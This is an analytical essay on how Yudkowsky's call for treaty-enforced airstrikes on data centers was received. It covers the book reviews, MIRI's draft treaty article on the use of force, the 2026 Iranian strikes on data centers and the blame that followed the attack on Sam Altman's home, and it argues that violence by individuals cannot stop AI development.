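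The paper may get a milder reception than the essay because it presents strikes as a last resort and as something rivals would do anyway out of self-interest, whereas Yudkowsky asks governments to become willing to carry them out. But the usual objections to the essay, including the objection to bombing itself, apply to the paper at least as strongly. Alioto, Shapira's opponent in debate, disliked the idea of one country deciding "unilaterally" to bomb another, and deterrence in the paper works through such unilateral decisions.

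The other explanation is who made the proposal and how they framed it. Schmidt and Wang are business leaders known in Washington, and the three wrote in the vocabulary of strategists. The participant who thought the damage had faded said the two proposals looked fairly similar from a distance, but Yudkowsky had not mentioned escalation ladders (agreed steps from mild responses to severe ones) or shown that he knew how hard it would be to get a treaty. This explanation also fits the case of Alioto, who would have accepted the words "sufficient enforcement".

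Hendrycks also appears in the documentary Weiss-Blatt reviewed, and she counted him among its "doomer" voices. She wrote that the audience should know if an interviewee had argued for destroying data centers by airstrike, but she raised this against Yudkowsky and not Hendrycks, although his paper was a year old by then. She had attacked Hendrycks repeatedly, so who wrote the paper can't fully explain the difference. She may not have connected a strategy paper with the phrase, which would be a small sign that the framing mattered.

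A simpler reason may be that the paper doesn't ask AI companies to stop. Most people who use the shorthand object to slowing AI down, and they criticized Hendrycks in 2024 over a bill that would have regulated companies. The two texts differ in their authors, their vocabulary and what they would cost the industry, so one critic's omission can't show which difference mattered most, though it does count against the idea that the strikes alone provoke the reaction.

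### The strikes in the Gulf

A year after the paper appeared, Iran attacked data centers during its war with the United States and Israel. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that both were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris. It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit that site, but Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls the attack the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime.

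On 31 March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, and the Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. On 3 April, the Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate, the data center that OpenAI was building with partners in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because Iran had already carried out such strikes, and because American and allied forces increasingly rely on AI in their decisions.

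Iran chose these targets for reasons related to the war, not to enforce a ban on AI, and the defense writers accordingly discussed resilience, sovereignty and military targeting. *The Loom to the Data Center* (2026), a blog post of 12 April, was an exception. It summarizes an article from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge that predicted violent resistance to AI. The post mentions Yudkowsky's argument that "even bombing data centers" might be necessary to prevent a rogue superintelligence, then presents Iran's threat to Stargate as proof that such dangers were no longer theoretical. It leaves out the treaty and makes a wartime threat against an American company look like part of a revolt against AI.

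Weiss-Blatt's complaint about advocates for "bombing data centers" appeared on 2 April, a month after Iran's first strikes on data centers and a day after the reported second attack on Bahrain. Her article did not mention Iran. She still used the phrase to refer to Yudkowsky, who had nothing to do with Iran's reasons for the strikes.

The strikes are weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because the countries were already fighting and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. They do show that drones can disable a data center and that the damage spreads well beyond the building. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments. Even a cluster that trains the most powerful models may share its site or power supply with ordinary services, and neither the essay nor the shorthand addresses what happens to the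 people who depend on those services.

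## Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky took his case for force to a much wider public in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, a system that would think and plan better than all of humanity together. The book argues that if any company or government builds one with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. The first part explains why, the second tells a story in which an AI called Sable kills everyone, and the last sets out what governments should do, including when to use force.

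### What the book proposes

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that bans further progress toward superintelligence. Under it, anyone who puts together more than eight of the best chips of 2024 would have to let an international authority monitor them. In 2023, Yudkowsky asked for large GPU clusters to be shut down and computing power to be capped, but he gave no figure for either. By comparison, Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that companies now use tens of thousands of chips for their largest training runs. A run that keeps 20,000 chips busy for three months would take eight chips 625 years, so nobody could repeat it in secret with a handful of them.

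That arithmetic holds only while the methods stay the same. If researchers learned to train the same system with a thousandth of the calculations, eight chips could do it in under eight months. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the ceiling. The book adds a ban on some of the research. *Book Review*, published in Transformer, which covers AI and its politics, says the authors think it should not be legal to go on publishing work on "more efficient and powerful AI techniques". The Time essay proposed no limits on what scientists may publish, and this rule would affect people who have never owned a data center.

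*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The reviewer adds that they would do this even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the comparison as "data centers are more dangerous than nuclear weapons", so either the book makes it twice or one reviewer quoted loosely. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, then data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons. Whether they are more dangerous also depends on how likely that is, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares and most of their critics disagree about.

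The word "conventional" is an improvement on the Time essay. In 2023, Yudkowsky ruled out nuclear strikes only in a note on Twitter, which readers of the magazine may not have seen. The book also lists cyberattacks and sabotage alongside airstrikes, which gives governments options other than bombing.

### From one sentence to a treaty article

Members of both houses of Congress, among others, asked the book's authors what legislation would help, and MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, presents it as a preliminary sketch for a time when world leaders have recognized the danger. The authors say there that they aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. In November 2025, the team published a fuller agreement of more than fifty pages, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses.

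Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", deals with the use of force. The table compares it with the airstrike sentence and with reviewers' accounts of the book.

| | Airstrike sentence (2023) | Book, in the reviewers' accounts (2025) | Draft treaty, Article XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | states in the agreement, by implication | an international coalition | any member state, on its own decision |
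| Against whom | a country outside the agreement | "rogue" states and data centers | any state or other actor, member or not |
| On what condition | intelligence reports a GPU cluster | a rogue state builds AI and milder measures fail | credible evidence of banned work toward superintelligence, with sanctions and diplomacy first except in emergencies |
| By what means | airstrike | cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional airstrikes | cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military action against hardware |
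| For what purpose | to keep the moratorium from failing | to enforce the ban | to prevent superintelligence, with conquest and regime change excluded |
| At what accepted risk | war between states | nuclear war | escalation, which members promise to avoid among themselves |

The 2023 sentence covered only countries that had stayed out. The draft would also let members strike a member that cheats, so "treaties with teeth" describes it better than it describes the Time essay. Members would also promise not to retaliate if another member struck their data centers in accordance with the rules. Someone on LessWrong had asked whether supporters of Yudkowsky's plan would back Chinese and Russian bombs on an American data center if the United States refused to join. The draft would allow such an attack, and would also allow it if the United States joined and cheated. The Senate seems very unlikely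 to ratify those terms.

The draft treaty also settles who decides on a strike, which the essay left open. John Alioto, Shapira's opponent in the 2026 debate, wrongly took the essay to mean that a single signatory could decide alone to strike, but the draft treaty does allow this. A council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could recommend action, but no signatory would need its permission to strike. The council would review every strike afterward and could call for sanctions on a state that misused the article. In the notes to the draft on *If Anyone Builds It*, the drafters hope that deadlines of hours and days will let states wait for a ruling, and they concede that no treaty can stop a state from acting for its own security. Shapira's version, in which states act under a treaty adopted by international vote, sounds more collective than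 MIRI's.

The drafters argue that international law would permit a strike, which Yudkowsky had not argued in 2023. They cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act preemptively. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it allows force before one happens. A government that builds a data center because it expects to get rich is not attacking anyone in the usual sense. Treaty members could agree to treat the project as an attack, but that agreement would not bind a country outside the treaty, so the legal question remains open for the case Yudkowsky raised in 2023.

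The drafters set the limit for unmonitored clusters at sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, twice the book's figure, and give three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a cluster that inspectors would have to monitor. They also presume that anyone who trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove intent, but a state could treat a company with a harmless purpose as a threat to humanity. As a safeguard, any action must be necessary and proportionate.

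The Time essay did not address harm to civilians and essential services. The drafters would also require attackers to minimize it, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That qualification looks large after the drone strikes in the Gulf, which interrupted banking and payments.

### What five reviewers made of the strikes

The fifth review compared here is Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), published in Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy, one of the groups whose licensing proposals Weiss-Blatt had called authoritarian.

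| Review | How it describes the strikes | Is the agreement there? | Does it link the strikes to the 2023 essay? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | a coalition destroys "rogue data centers", even at the risk of nuclear war | yes, as a coalition and "militarized international bodies" | no | "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" |
| Transformer | treaties "backed by the threat of bombing data centers" | yes | no | understandable given the authors' beliefs, but badly presented |
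| Astral Codex Ten | a coalition bombs a rogue state's data centers if necessary, despite nuclear threats | yes, with inspections | no | normal arms control, with too much emphasis on it |
| Collier | no mention | only as international monitoring | no | the chip rules are "draconian" and follow from unproven beliefs |
| Kraus | no mention | yes | no | drastic, and milder measures could also help |

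All three reviewers who mention the strikes also mention the treaty in some form, and none claims that Yudkowsky and Soares want a nuclear first strike. Two of the three use the shorthand almost word for word. Transformer's reviewer writes of "bombing data centers", and Alexander writes that the coalition "should bomb the data centers anyway". Both take the danger seriously, and Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary people. Yudkowsky never used those words, but readers who respect him chose them when summarizing his book. The phrase is not by itself a sign of bad faith, and it misleads far less when the previous sentence mentions the treaty.

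#### Rejecting the book

Reason's reviewer objects to the whole program, including the strikes, arguing that a ban on a useful general-purpose technology, enforced by armed international bodies, would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". That seems too strong, since most people have lived under nuclear inspections for decades without noticing them. But few private companies own uranium centrifuges, while many own a few dozen AI chips, so AI inspectors would have far more sites to check.

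The reviewer also overstates the ban by saying that all AI research must stop. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting to shut down the research and development "that could result in superintelligence". They would ban a great deal because they don't know where the danger begins, but MIRI's draft would still let members run some AI systems under supervision. Their claim that the ban would make little difference to most people's daily lives depends on the ban being limited in this way.

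After condemning the book's "medicine", the reviewer argues separately against its "diagnosis", whereas Andreessen treats the remedy as evidence about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer thinks this definition assumes the conclusion, because it requires any intelligent system to shape the world. The reviewer argues that language models only predict, just as Google Maps predicts a commute but can't drive the car, and that engineers write the parts of an AI agent that plan and act. The reviewer also expects that even a superintelligence would struggle with markets and societies, because more computation wouldn't make it possible to forecast them.

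The point about definitions is fair, but the account of AI agents is doubtful. Companies now reward language models during training for completing long tasks, so much of the planning happens inside the trained model. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument, which Kraus recounts with the example of a chess engine. The engine doesn't need feelings to defend its queen, because training for success produces behavior that looks like wanting to win.

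Reason's reviewer also fears that talk of inevitable extinction invites terrorism, much as Solana did in 2023. The reviewer notes that the book warns against such violence in a two-sentence footnote, saying it would not work. The Time essay had no such warning. A footnote gives the warning little prominence in a book meant to persuade a general audience that they and their children are about to die.

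#### Accepting the demand and disliking the delivery

Transformer's reviewer calls the book's remedies "draconian" but finds the call for them "completely understandable". If a superintelligence may appear without warning, the reviewer reasons, the next training run could be the fatal one, and stopping now may be sensible. The reviewer objects that the book doesn't explain the choice of these measures or why others would fail, and that it presents its policies in "the most shocking way possible". The reviewer thinks it should have pointed out that the threat of military force backs all international agreements.

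That advice would have made the book more soothing but less accurate, because what the book proposes is unusual. Nobody goes to war over most broken agreements, and one of the LessWrong debaters had pointed out that states rarely do so even over breaches of arms treaties.

Alexander gives similar advice for a different reason. He thinks Yudkowsky's bad-faith critics "take great delight" in the part about bombing rogue states, and he would have said only that the coalition will follow the usual arms control playbook, to deprive them of material. He considers the strikes a normal part of that playbook. In his view, nobody plans to start a third world war over Iranian centrifuges, but governments have to "at least credibly bluff" that they would use force.

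Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose bluffing. A coalition that sometimes bluffs makes a miscalculation like Russia's in Yudkowsky's 2023 example more likely, which is a reason to say plainly what it will do. The treaty's drafters give the same reason for spelling out the use of force, though they admit that similar agreements often leave it implicit. They add that a written article can limit the use of force, which an unwritten threat cannot.

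Their argument is good for a treaty, whose intended reader is a government that might cheat. It is weaker for a book sold to the public, whose readers don't need to be deterred. Still, if they had hidden the strikes in the treaty text, critics would eventually have noticed and accused them of concealment, with some justification.

Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten makes a better objection to the emphasis. He doesn't doubt that the major powers could run a decent arms control regime once they agreed on one, as they have several times before. He asks how anyone would get them to agree, and compares the detailed plans for chip control to socialists deciding who will have which job after the revolution. The answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that politicians should signal that they are open to a treaty if others are, while everyone else spreads the word, protests and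 votes. An airstrike could enforce a ban only after these efforts had produced one.

#### Leaving the strikes out

Collier and Kraus discuss the book's proposed policy without mentioning force. Kraus writes that the treaty would provide for monitoring most of the world's high-performance chips, but does not say what would happen to a country that refuses. The omission makes the proposal sound milder than it is. Critics who use the shorthand, by contrast, mention the bombing but leave out the treaty.

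Collier nevertheless makes the objection most relevant to the strikes. She is worried about superintelligence, but she argues that the chip rules depend on a specific view of how the danger will arise. In that view, one AI suddenly races ahead of all the others, improving its own code until the amount of hardware hardly matters. Many researchers who share her worry instead expect several competing systems to improve over years, which would leave time to catch the dangerous ones and correct mistakes.

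The LessWrong debaters had split over the same point, since risking a war over one cluster makes far more sense if a single system could decide everyone's fate. Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, denied that his arguments depend on a sudden leap. She was not persuaded. Without such a leap, she finds it hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

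Yudkowsky could answer the narrower question of the strikes. A country that defied a worldwide ban would pull ahead even if its progress were slow, because everyone else would have stopped, and no rival systems would hold its AI in check. But slow progress would also give the coalition years to try sanctions and sabotage before it had to consider an airstrike. The speed of the final step therefore affects how soon strikes would be needed, even if it doesn't affect whether the country is dangerous.

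Two other reviewers question the same assumption. Alexander says he doesn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to go "from zero to scary" too fast for anyone to notice, and he complains that their story about Sable relies on an invented technique to make this happen. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. He also thinks the disruption AI causes along the way, such as lost jobs or an attack with biological weapons, might alarm the public enough to bring regulation. The three reviewers disagree about whether the book is good, but they all think it doesn't adequately defend the sudden leap.

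#### Treating the forecast as the main question

Some of the coverage focused on the book's prediction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) provides some of the historical perspective that Tyler Cowen asked for in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares list catastrophic risks that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The reviewer answers with predictions of catastrophe that failed, including Malthus on population, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer concedes that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Past failures are a reason to want stronger evidence before accepting Yudkowsky's forecast, particularly when acting on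 it might lead to war, but they can't show that the forecast is wrong.

Just before the book came out, The New York Times (2025) published a profile whose headline, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, echoes the title of the Time essay. The headline identifies Yudkowsky by the shutdown he wants, as Futurism had identified him by the bombing.

### How the authors defend enforcement

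Yudkowsky and Soares answer many objections in an online supplement to the book. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* addresses the problem behind the airstrike sentence. They first respond that no country would refuse a ban if its leaders understood the threat. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but hasn't used them, because it doesn't want to be destroyed.

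Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect some country to defect are imagining different odds. They accept that a reckless government might build an AI that had a 95% chance of making it rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But they believe building a superintelligence with current methods is closer to suicide, so a government that understood this would have nothing to gain from it.

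The plan's need for force therefore depends on how many governments come to share Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Alexander puts the danger below 25%, and says that most people in AI safety think there is some chance, "5 or 15 or 30 percent", that AI turns catastrophically against humanity. A president who consulted those people would hear odds much closer to those that Yudkowsky and Soares admit might tempt a reckless state. A 15% chance of catastrophe is frightening enough that persuasion could still bring in most countries, but the coalition would have to deter the rest.

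Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country is determined to press ahead with superintelligence, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all declaring that they would treat an attempt to build it as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who thought those countries were mistaken probably wouldn't want to test them. Russia was the holdout in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, so including it in the coalition makes this an easier case. The supplement also addresses the harder case, saying that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country chose to escalate.

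They cite eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war and the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as evidence that such a regime can work. MIRI's drafters add the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These examples are closer to the proposal than Israel's attack on Osirak alone, because they include pressure short of bombing and, in Iraq's case, a strike that followed a dispute with international inspectors.

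But Iran and Iraq had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither shows what happens to a country that never signed. The drafters' footnote on If Anyone Builds It is more informative about that. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The drafters want a stricter rule than the nuclear one because, they say, a superintelligence cannot be allowed to appear even once. By that standard, the regime they use as a model failed four times. Iran also looks like a worse example now than when they wrote, since the United States and Israel were at war with it within nine months of the June strike.

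In a later LessWrong post about the agreement, Abecassis calls it "a defensive military coalition", a more candid label than "treaty enforcement", and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. One reader of the Time essay had objected that treaties authorize force against an outsider only when the outsider attacks first, as NATO's does. Abecassis in effect accepts the model of a defensive alliance but treats building a superintelligence as the attack. Whether other countries would see a half-built data center as an attack depends on whether they believe the forecast.

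### Reviews against the 2023 headlines

The reviewers were more accurate than the 2023 headlines. Those headlines were all about airstrikes, the destruction of data centers or nuclear war, while Reason, Transformer, Asterisk and Lawfare mentioned none of these in the titles of their reviews. This is probably partly because the airstrike was news in 2023, and the book's own title was already alarming. The reviewers also had more space, and the book they were reviewing included the word "conventional".

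The reviews differ less from the 2023 articles than from the articles' headlines. Alexander covers all six parts of the check, including the threat of nuclear retaliation, which Data Center Dynamics left out. Reason's reviewer leaves out the steps before a strike, and Transformer's leaves out who would carry it out and the risk of war. None of the three reviewers says plainly that the target could be a country that never signed. They write "rogue" or say that the rules would apply globally. Futurism and Vice, despite their faults, did quote the words "a country outside the agreement".

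None of the five reviewers connects the strikes to the Time essay, and critics who use the shorthand have mostly ignored the book's wording. In her April 2026 review of the documentary, Weiss-Blatt quoted the sentence from the 2023 Time essay. Alioto and Shapira also debated that essay in 2026, although MIRI had by then published Article XII, which is closer to what Alioto objected to.

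## Blame after the April 2026 attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, eight days after Weiss-Blatt complained about advocates for "bombing data centers", someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The fire damaged a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Prosecutors allege that he threw the device and then threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill anyone inside.

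Federal prosecutors charged the suspect with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under American law. The more serious state charges include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, as Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, and carry penalties of 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

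The accused man's public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime, at best" and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him. On 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August after the defendant asked for more time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

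The second incident came two days after the fire. Police arrested two people whom they accused of firing shots from a car outside the house. Authorities released both on 16 April without charges, and the district attorney's office said it was still investigating, according to The Guardian's *How a Fiery Attack on Sam Altman's Home Unfolded* (2026). Authorities attributed only the fire to hatred of AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*. Some commentators still gave both incidents the same motive. The Dossier opened with "Twice in one weekend" and described both as the work of people acting on the ideas of "AI Doomers", although nobody had reported what the two people arrested over the shooting thought about AI.

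### What the suspect read and wrote

In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) described a three-part document that police found when they arrested Moreno-Gama. He appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the first part, the author says he killed or tried to kill Altman and lists the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. The second part concerns "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos named no book, essay or author that the suspect drew on, and the complaint mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the Time essay.

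The agent did quote a motive, the author's statement that if he was going to tell others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Solana had proposed much the same test of sincerity in 2023, though as a reason to disbelieve people who fear AI. It is a bad test to spread because the only way to pass it is to commit a crime.

The suspect posted online as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the uprising against thinking machines in the science-fiction series *Dune*. In January, producers of the podcast *The Last Invention* interviewed him for an episode about radical opponents of AI. The Guardian reported that he told them he had moved between political beliefs before becoming interested in Yudkowsky's arguments. Garry Tan writes in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* that the suspect recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an online forum four months before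 the attack. Tan is hostile to everyone he describes, and he calls the suspect a member of the activist group PauseAI, which the group denies. But the detail about the book is plausible given what the suspect told the podcast.

He also published essays on Substack, and The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quoted one called "A Eulogy for Man". He compared the arrival of advanced AI to more advanced peoples conquering less advanced ones. He complained that "a few insecure men at the top" had made the choice for everyone else, and he praised the figure of the Warrior, who is willing to die and kill for ideas.

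There is good evidence that Yudkowsky's forecast influenced the suspect, but none in the complaint or these reports that the Time essay did. He may have read the essay, since anyone looking for Yudkowsky's arguments could easily find it. But the alleged plan doesn't resemble the essay's airstrike sentence or the "bomb the data centers" shorthand. Someone who took the shorthand literally would have gone to a data center, but the suspect allegedly went to Altman's house and an office, carrying a list of people.

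In one post he had suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs". The phrase alludes to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. In the January interview, he described his more extreme posts as provocation. Whether or not he meant the suggestion at the time, an attack on a chief executive at home is much closer to that killing than to anything Yudkowsky has proposed.

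### Who blamed whom

Altman himself first connected the attack to the press. The New Yorker had just published a long, unflattering profile of him, and in a blog post hours after the fire he called the profile "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said "incendiary" was a bad word choice. He also wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

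Others blamed people who warn about extinction from AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", slightly misquoting the title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, connected it to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers". *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes both.

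Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's posts on Discord and concluded that he had been radicalized over a long period. She told Fortune that when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports her view that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young and anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". Her accusation therefore doesn't depend on the airstrike sentence, which she had quoted in her review of the documentary only days earlier.

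The table shows which texts and ideas each critic blamed, as far as their reported remarks go.

| | What they blamed | The Time essay? | The airstrikes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | the claim in the 2025 book's title | no | no |
| Lehane | the doomers' "dark view of humanity" | no | no |
| Weiss-Blatt, in Fortune | repeated claims that extinction is imminent | no | no |
| The Dossier | an ideology in which extinction could justify anything | yes, by title | no |
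| Tan | the same ideology, its donors and the press | yes | yes |
| Balik | confusing, quasi-religious talk about AI | yes, when Shapira raised it | yes |

Most of those assigning blame did not mention the airstrikes. The forecast of extinction was a more natural target, since the suspect had written about it at length and the title of the 2025 book was easy to quote in a tweet. Marc Andreessen had done as much as anyone to publicize the airstrikes, but he came up mainly when people recalled his past remarks. Shapira recalled that in 2023 Andreessen had seized on the mention of airstrikes as proof that people who fear extinction had crossed into violence, which matches Andreessen's essay of June 2023.

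### How a sentence about states became incitement

Only Tan's article makes the full argument that the airstrike sentence led to the firebombing. He wrote that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers" and thought the risk of a nuclear exchange preferable to a completed training run. The claim about nuclear risk roughly summarizes something Yudkowsky wrote, but the claim about airstrikes omits that he meant strikes by states enforcing an agreement against a country outside it. Tan concluded that a 20-year-old "took those words at face value". At face value, Yudkowsky was asking governments to enforce a treaty with their air forces, which an individual with a firebomb cannot do.

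The word "violence" makes the connection between Yudkowsky's proposal and the attacks seem closer than it is. An airstrike by a coalition is violence in one sense, so in that sense Yudkowsky has called for violence, and a person who throws a firebomb can look as though he has answered the call. But the airstrike and the firebombing are acts by different people, for different purposes, under different rules. Someone could use the same reasoning to accuse every supporter of income tax of inciting armed robbery, since both take money under threat of force.

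Yudkowsky once found half of that argument convincing. He opened *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with a quotation from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who wrote that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a child, Yudkowsky concluded from it that government is violence. He still accepts that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but he now thinks most people are right to feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for street violence.

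Tan also grouped the airstrikes with statements that concern individuals much more directly. He reports that a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety said on camera that people should walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". If the quotation is accurate and complete, it is far better evidence of incitement than the airstrike sentence, because it describes something a reader could do. Listing them together makes the airstrike sentence look like a larger-scale version of the same suggestion.

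Tan also linked the fire to an attack in Indianapolis four days earlier, when somebody fired thirteen shots into the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a local data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Tan called the two attacks "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology", but the note doesn't mention extinction, and people oppose data centers in their own towns for many reasons, including electricity prices. The shorthand makes it easy to confuse this local opposition with Yudkowsky's position, because "bomb the data centers" leaves out the treaty and sounds as if it were about a nearby building.

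Yudkowsky doesn't think local data center bans would help much. He wrote that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country, and that a state that refuses to host data centers may keep its electricity cheaper for a while but won't prevent the end of the world.

In his debate with Steven Balik, Shapira brought the sentence back into the argument by focusing on the Time essay. He had asked on Twitter for opponents who saw a connection between the essay and the attack, and he considered it a good stand-in for everything published since. Balik began by talking about investors, workers who feel left out, and the "magical thinking" in public messages from both MIRI and the AI companies. He wanted OpenAI and its competitors to explain in down-to-earth language what they were building and who would benefit.

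Near the end of the discussion, Balik called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", a blend of "esoteric" and "terrorist". Shapira asked whether that wasn't rather incendiary, and reminded him that they had been agreeing throughout that the essay didn't really call for bombing. Balik answered that he would use the word if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes, and that it was "all nonsense" anyway. He also said he thought Yudkowsky was mostly full of hot air. It's hard to take this as a considered claim that the essay incites terrorism. Defenders kept returning to the airstrike sentence to clear Yudkowsky of the charge, and in doing so they probably gave it more attention than most of his critics did that month.

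### If politics fails, what rules out violence?

The Dossier makes a better argument than Tan does, and it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes. The writer asks what moral framework allows people who expect extinction to stop at opinion pieces and conference speeches. On the utilitarian view that many effective altruists hold, in which the right act is the one with the best consequences, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. The writer accepts that people would try petitions first, but asks "what then?" if coalitions fail, democracy proves too slow and the companies keep going. The essay concludes that these people have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". Krishnan's phrase "the logical outcome" amounts to the same claim.

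The belief that AI is likely to kill everyone justifies violence only if someone also believes that peaceful politics won't stop it, that only consequences matter, and that attacking people or buildings would help. Anyone who rejects one of these four beliefs can consistently oppose violence. For example, a pacifist can put the chance of extinction at 99% and still refuse to hurt anyone.

Yudkowsky rejects the last belief. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that a ban on superintelligence can work only if it holds everywhere, and that no individual attack can bring such a ban about. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut down his lab, Google would replace him. If Google gave up, its researchers would go to other companies. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. No single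 researcher's discovery is essential either, since someone else would make it a few months later.

He contrasts this with causes in which partial success is possible. Stopping one coal-fired power station slightly reduces warming, and persuading one state to ban abortion prevents some abortions, which opponents of abortion would count as a success. But he argues that stopping 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death a little rather than save 5% of humanity. He compares a violent response to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, where neither the parent's desperation nor the terribleness of the act makes it work.

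He adds that violence would make the ban less likely, because factions that abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians. He says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known research on this compares campaigns to topple governments or end occupations, which only loosely resemble a campaign for a treaty, so I would not rely much on the numbers.

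The mechanism doesn't depend on the statistics, though. The treaty he wants requires persuading governments, and governments don't like to be seen giving in to firebombings.

He concedes that stopping some research would gain a little time, and a consistent utilitarian could ask whether that time is worth having. The answer depends on how an attack affects the chance of a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban would save eight billion people and that an attack lowers the chance of getting one by a thousandth. The attack would then cause eight million expected deaths, and the company would replace the executive it removed. Governments that see AI as a military priority would also protect the laboratories, so a violent campaign would have to defeat the American and Chinese states, which is much harder than winning votes in their legislatures.

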